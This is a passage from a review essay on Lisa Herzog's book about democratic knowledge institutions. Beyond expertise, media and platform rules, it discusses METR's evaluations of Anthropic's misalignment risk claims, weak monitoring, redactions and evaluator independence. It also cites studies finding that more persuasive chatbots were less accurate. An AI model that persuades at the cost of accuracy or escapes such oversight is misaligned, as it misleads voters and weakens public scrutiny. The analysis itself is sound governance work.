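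The case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, whose knowledge scientists ignored after Chernobyl, is more hopeful. Officials of the farmers' union, who knew both farming and the bureaucracy, mediated between the two sides, and trust grew when scientists visited the farms more regularly (p. 208). Such visits are possible within one county, but climate scientists could hardly visit everyone who depends on their research.

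### Can experts police themselves?

A critic could object that professions have always asked for trust and have used it to protect their own members. Herzog accepts that professionalism can be a self-serving ideology, and notes that as an academic she belongs to a privileged community (p. 185, note 46). She wants institutions that give experts good incentives (p. 186), rather than relying on their altruism, and she involves outsiders, including journalists, courts and citizens' assemblies.

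This doesn't fully answer the critic. If outsiders know too little to hold experts to account, they may also know too little to tell which experts deserve trust. Laypeople can look at credentials and at whether experts agree, but Herzog concedes that malign actors can imitate at least some of these signs (p. 194). She also cites a mathematical model by the philosopher Justin Bruner of how communities police their members (p. 194, note 85). When cheating is rare, looking for it is hardly worth the effort, so members look less, and cheating may therefore be easiest when a community's record is best. Cheating then increases until looking for it is worthwhile again.

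However, laypeople can judge the arrangements under which experts work, even if they cannot judge the findings. They can ask who pays the experts, who can suppress a result and what happens to those who disagree. Answering these questions takes some effort, but it does not require advanced training in the subject.

### An AI company and its evaluators

Herzog writes that independent knowledge is especially important for holding to account "powerful private actors with their own expert communities" (p. 196). AI developers fit that description, though her chapter on experts doesn't discuss AI.

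Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a risk report in August 2026 that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, which contained material withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence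 suggested.

Much of this fits the partnership model. Outside experts told the public something it couldn't have found out for itself, and said how uncertain they were. They also disclosed their terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. Anthropic's decision to let such a critical review appear is some evidence of good faith. But the public never sees a review that a company has vetoed, so it can't tell from the published ones how a more damaging review would have fared.

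For other work, Anthropic has given METR more access. In October it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its reason was that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. METR staff had been at the company since August, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

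Readers can't check most of the basis for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to reveal this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also questioned the company's judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

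The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White said the missing information is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. People who fear a race between companies will see the second point as a safety reason, but a company also has a business interest in not helping its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

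Under Herzog's model, experts need not publish everything, but the public must have some part in the arrangement. Here, the public's elected representatives could not see the evidence. In Britain, a small committee of parliamentarians already examines classified material from the intelligence services. A similar committee could examine what AI companies withhold, though it would need its own technical staff.

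Some evaluators want more openness too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones, and companies can learn from each other's safety work. This amounts to asking for peer review, which Herzog regards as central to any expert community. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But when a company removes most of the best evidence, scientists elsewhere have to trust METR's judgement in much the way laypeople do.

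People disagree about whether METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics attack some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long warned about AI.

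Both complaints are examples of O'Neill's tension, because many people who understand these models well enough to assess them also know the people who build them. Recruiting evaluators from a wider range of backgrounds would help and also serve epistemic justice, but training them takes time.

Money seems to be a smaller problem than access, which is harder to replace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, as Bot Mutiny notes. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But an evaluator who falls out with an AI company can test only what the company sells to everyone, whereas a doctor who falls out with a hospital keeps her licence.

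The partnership model fits AI developers badly because it assumes an expert community with its own standards and some distance from those who profit. The people who know most about Anthropic's unreleased models work for Anthropic, which also controls the models and the records of their training. Medical researchers could study smokers without asking the tobacco companies, which is how the public learned that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody can study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Disclosure and a professional ethos will therefore achieve less in AI than in medicine, and the public has a stronger case for a legal right of access.

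So far, the arrangements in the United States are voluntary. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as including a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic already uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Such outside checks fit the partnership model. But a company that hires its auditor may be able to replace one it dislikes, and auditors paid by the firms they assess can be too generous, as the rating agencies were before 2008.

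It is also unclear what standards the auditors would apply to the companies. Accountants have accounting standards, but Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might escape human control, and that most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

Two examples in or near Herzog's discussion suggest a stronger arrangement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board that inspects and can punish the auditors of public companies. Herzog also cites a proposal to reserve seats on American drug approval panels for independent scientists who would speak for the public (p. 196, note 99). For AI, a public body could choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies and guarantee their access. Citizens would still have to discuss how much risk to accept. METR and Anthropic can estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than most people,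 but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how low that chance should be.

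## What do citizens need in order to judge, offline and online?

Citizens need to learn about a risk, from AI or anything else, before they decide how much of it to accept. Many democratic theorists would give this job to minipublics, randomly chosen groups like those in Fishkin's experiments, whose meetings may end with a vote or a recommendation. Under lottocracy, government by citizens chosen by lot, such groups would take over some or all of the work of elected politicians. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, for example, proposes 300-person chambers, each responsible for a single policy area (p. 213).

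Herzog sees advantages in minipublics because their members resemble the population far more than most parliaments do, and few of them have ties to special interests. Other citizens can therefore treat a minipublic's conclusions as a guide to what they might think if they had time to study the matter. She finds this most useful for specialised questions, where most people would struggle to judge between experts (p. 220).

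But she suspects that minipublics look good partly because they are new (p. 214). Interested parties have had a long time to find loopholes in parliaments, whereas any new assembly would be run by enthusiasts. Caroline Lee, a sociologist who studied the professionals behind such events in the United States, found reason to worry that moderators and invited experts have too much influence on the results. Members who meet for three weekends also learn less than a full-time politician with staff and a library (p. 218). Parliaments could become more representative if parties trained more varied candidates and running for office cost less (pp. 216–217). Much depends on whether elections can improve in this way. The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks they will always favour the rich and charismatic, but Herzog is far less sure (p. 214, note 21).

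Minipublics also reach very few people. Suppose a country with 50 million adults held 100 a year, with 150 members each. Each year 15,000 people would take part, so someone who is an adult for 60 years would have less than a 2% chance of ever being a member. Everyone else would hear about the results from the media, and Herzog fears that hostile outlets would ridicule or ignore them (p. 220). She therefore treats selection by lot as one tool among many and gives more attention to institutions that reach everybody.

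### Schools, media and unions

Herzog thinks schools should teach children how to find out what they need to know, which she considers more important than doing well in surveys of political facts (p. 224). Pupils need to recognise reliable sources, understand statistics and argue with people who disagree with them. They can practise in classroom councils that make real decisions. In one promising method, "inoculation", people produce manipulative messages themselves to learn how the tricks work. She finds little evidence about which other lessons help, and a bad course could leave people falsely confident (p. 247). Pupils also can't learn to talk with people from other social classes if they never meet any, so she wants public schools good enough that rich parents have no reason to opt out (p. 226).

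Drawing on the communications scholar James Curran, Herzog argues that the media should give citizens a shared space in which they can follow the same issues. Smaller outlets should let minorities work out their positions before taking them to a wider public, and journalists should hold the powerful to account (pp. 230–234). Britain's shared space failed in the summer of 2019, when Brexit left almost no room in the news for an unusual rise in deaths and falling life expectancy, probably mostly among poorer people (p. 231).

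Markets fund less and less journalism because advertisers have moved online. Two thirds of American counties no longer have a daily newspaper (p. 230). Herzog favours a mixture of public and private outlets, since a government might silence a purely public system and corporate owners are unlikely to investigate corporate power. Research reviewed by the political scientist Toril Aalberg suggests that public broadcasters offer more political news than commercial ones, and that private outlets are more likely to offer it where public broadcasters are present (p. 234).

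But good journalism won't reach people who distrust it. Yochai Benkler and his colleagues found that American outlets from the centre to the left tended to correct each other's errors, while those on the right let falsehoods stand (pp. 228–229). This division began with partisan talk radio, before the internet. Benkler's group thinks the country most needs truthful centre-right outlets, which a public broadcaster could hardly replace.

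Unions and civil society organisations help people act on what they know. Someone who reads about pollution in her town may do nothing until a local group shows her that her neighbours are worried too. The group may also remember how earlier campaigns got the council to listen (pp. 236–237). Herzog gives unions special attention because they can reach workers who have little time for politics, and because their members pick up political information and practise arguing. Patrick Flavin found that American states with stronger unions represent citizens' opinions more equally (p. 238), though such states may also differ in other ways. Herzog concedes that unions have often neglected women and non-white workers, and that fewer and fewer American union members are working class. Supporting these organisations would often just mean removing obstacles, such as companies' anti-union tactics and long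 working hours.

### Do feeds trap people in bubbles?

The evidence available to Herzog gave little support to the "filter bubble" theory, which holds that search engines and social media show people only what fits their views (p. 11). Axel Bruns and his colleagues found that information flowed fairly freely across Twitter in Australia and Norway. Seth Flaxman's team examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans and found that social media brought people more material from the other side, though it also confirmed their views in some ways. Between 1996 and 2016, polarisation grew more among Americans who did not use the internet than among those who did. Herzog still accepted that falsehoods travelled faster than truths on Twitter.

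These studies mostly observed what people did, so they could not show how a different feed would have affected the same people. Newer experiments can test this by changing the feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans on X during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, people who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about two points colder.

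Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Turning the algorithm on made users' opinions on several issues more conservative. Turning it off did not reverse this, apparently because users kept following the activists they had discovered. Neither change had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

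So feeds can change political attitudes without shutting out the other side. The effects on hostility were small, and nobody knows how long they last. Herzog suggests that algorithms could show people the "other side" of an issue (p. 244), but the newer results make it doubtful that this would help. If the posts from that side are mostly angry, seeing them may make matters worse. In a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues, Republicans who spent a month following an account that shared liberal messages became more conservative.

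### Rules for the internet

Herzog's main proposal concerns what she calls metainformation, which is information about what kind of message one is seeing and where it comes from. Newspapers print advertisements and opinion pieces separately from reports, and readers trust each differently. In an online feed they all look similar, so an advertiser can pose as a reporter and a lobby group as concerned citizens (pp. 241–242).

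| Proposal | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Enforce existing laws against threats and libel online (p. 240) | People whom abuse would drive away can keep taking part |
| Label content by type and sponsor, and mark automated accounts (pp. 241–242) | Readers can adjust their trust at a glance |
| Archive political advertisements, and tell people when one targets them (p. 243) | Opponents and researchers can check claims that only a few voters saw |
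| Regulate deepfakes, manipulated videos of things people never said (p. 243) | People can go on trusting genuine videos |
| Ask users whether they really want to share an item, and separate "share" from "endorse" (p. 244) | People think before they pass on a falsehood |
| Give courts, elected users or citizen juries a part in moderation (pp. 245–246) | No company decides alone who may speak |
| Tax platforms' advertising income (p. 248) | The money pays for a better online public sphere |
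| Limit the size of closed groups (p. 277) | Messages to large audiences become public, so others can correct them |

Sponsors are easier to label than types of content. When Facebook began checking facts with the help of scientists, climate change deniers declared their posts to be "opinion", which exempted them (p. 245, note 197). Somebody would have to decide such cases, and Herzog doesn't want it to be the companies. Almost all the big platforms suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, and she points out that they could do the same to dissidents. Breaking up the companies would not solve this, because smaller ones would still need rules for speech.

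Herzog considered the European Union the most likely to take on the platforms (p. 247, note 204), and it has since put several of these ideas into law. The Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, requires platforms to label advertisements and say who paid for them. The largest must also keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Users can challenge a platform's decisions before independent bodies. The AI Act of 2024 requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick, a piece of misleading metainformation that suggested X had verified the account.

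Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political advertisers to disclose the sponsor and any targeting, and has restricted the use of personal data. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Herzog wrote that if warnings made microtargeting unattractive, "all the better" (p. 243). But the companies' decision also hurts small parties that advertise openly, while politicians can still post for free.

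Elsewhere the changes are narrower. Since November 2023, Britain has required much online campaign material to show who is behind it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, when the person shown asks them to. Herzog's more unusual ideas, such as chambers of elected users and limits on closed groups, have not caught on, and WhatsApp raised its group size limit from 256 to 1,024 members in 2022.

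### Do the proposals reach chatbots?

Chatbots became a mass source of information after Herzog wrote the book. A conversation with one resembles the microtargeted advertisements she worried about, because others can't see it and point out what is wrong. Chatbots can also be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

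Persuasion need not harm knowledge, because good teachers change minds too. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Labels mainly protect against disguise, which may not be the biggest danger here. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The two groups did not get equal amounts of persuasion, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up. Even 1 point could also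 decide a close election. Still, a rule against hidden persuasion would not have prevented the larger effect.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine may not help much either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments, some of them labeled as AI-generated. Most people believed the labels, but the AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive.

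A public archive would not work for chatbots, because nobody could publish private conversations without exposing the users. Herzog's more general demand for oversight is easier to apply to them. She suggests that independent experts should examine the algorithms that rank posts, even if the companies keep them secret from the public (p. 246, note 202). Experts could likewise test whether a chatbot favours one side and how accurate it is when it argues. A law could also require companies to disclose when somebody has paid for a chatbot to promote a view. Under these rules, a chatbot could still legally argue openly and well for a bad policy, as a person can, but unlike a person it could talk to millions of voters at once.

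### Inequality, trust and work

Herzog argues that even good schools and platforms will achieve less if people have reasons not to be honest with each other. She imagines two countries (pp. 252–254). In Alphaland, incomes are fairly equal and children attend the same schools. A company's boss may meet an employee who heads the neighbourhood association. In Betaland, the classes live apart, and hardly anyone from a poor family becomes a scientist. When scientists recommend a vaccine, many people in Alphaland can ask a cousin who knows the field, while poorer people in Betaland hear the same advice from an elite they can't expect to join.

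Inequality also distorts what people say. People hide their opinions from those who could sack them, so the powerful hear mostly agreement (pp. 255–257). The powerful may also listen less. In experiments by Leigh Tost and her colleagues, people who had just written about a time when they felt powerful were less willing to take advice.

Herzog's main evidence comes from surveys, in which more people agree that "most people can be trusted" in more equal countries and American states (p. 259). But trust could also produce equality, since people who trust each other may be more willing to pay for a welfare state. Honest government could also produce both. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner, on whom she relies, reject the explanation that trust produces equality and describe a vicious circle of inequality, distrust and corruption. Herzog adds that even if causes run in both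 directions, it makes sense to start with inequality, because governments can reduce it directly but cannot engineer trust (p. 259, note 43). That is reasonable if inequality causes at least part of the damage. If corruption causes most of it, redistribution by a corrupt government might achieve little.

The survey question is also about trust in people in general, and someone may trust strangers not to steal without believing what they say about vaccines. Herzog assumes that these two kinds of trust are related. That seems likely, but the surveys were not designed to test it.

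Many people regularly deal with others from different backgrounds at work. If they fear their bosses, they learn that honesty does them no good. Herzog wants protection against arbitrary dismissal, and works councils that can stand up to management (p. 266). In a German study, employees who had a say at work and could talk openly about unions tended to hold more democratic and less racist or sexist attitudes (p. 267). However, people with democratic attitudes may seek out such workplaces or speak up more in any job. Herzog acknowledges that research on whether democracy at work increases political participation has been inconclusive. A better test would follow the same employees before and after a legal reform gave them more say.

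### Can captured governments reform themselves?

All these reforms need governments willing to pass them, but powerful private interests often bend public institutions to serve themselves, which economists call capture. Suppose a subsidy costs each of 300 million people $1 and gives ten firms $30 million each. No citizen has much reason to fight it, while each firm could profitably spend millions defending it. Herzog's example is the official dietary advice of the US Department of Agriculture, which for decades reflected lobbying by grain growers, dairy producers and sellers of processed food more than research on nutrition (p. 281). Libertarians conclude that governments should do less, but Herzog replies that food companies would then probably give the advice themselves.

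She would instead involve independent experts and civil society organisations in making laws, and strengthen the journalists who expose lobbying. Citizens chosen by lot are harder to buy, and simpler rules would help voters see whom to blame. Above all, she wants less inequality, so that the rich have less money to spend on influence (pp. 282–283). But capture is one reason governments don't reduce inequality, so her main remedy depends on partly solving the problem first. She also admits that the question of who guards the guardians has no final answer.

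Néron doubts that Herzog takes her opponents seriously enough. In his view, free market thinking owes its success to decades of organised, well-financed activism that her account neglects. Some of its beneficiaries spread misinformation and lobby to destroy public institutions, so he asks whether she is "a bit overoptimistic". He expects her to answer that even a harsh diagnosis needs a hopeful theory of what institutions could achieve. That answer would justify writing the book, but it wouldn't tell reformers how to defeat a well-funded opponent. Herzog says there are plenty of ideas for reform but political will is lacking (p. 248).

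The European laws are some evidence against Néron's pessimism, since the EU passed them despite heavy lobbying by some of the world's richest companies. Companies can still resist when officials put a law into practice, where the details are too dull for most voters to follow. *Knowledge, Data, and the Governance of ‘Boring Things’* (van Maanen 2024), part of the Œconomia symposium, connects Herzog's work with the governance of data. An archive of advertisements seems to be one of these boring things. The Commission found that X's archive was slow to use and left out basic facts such as who had paid.
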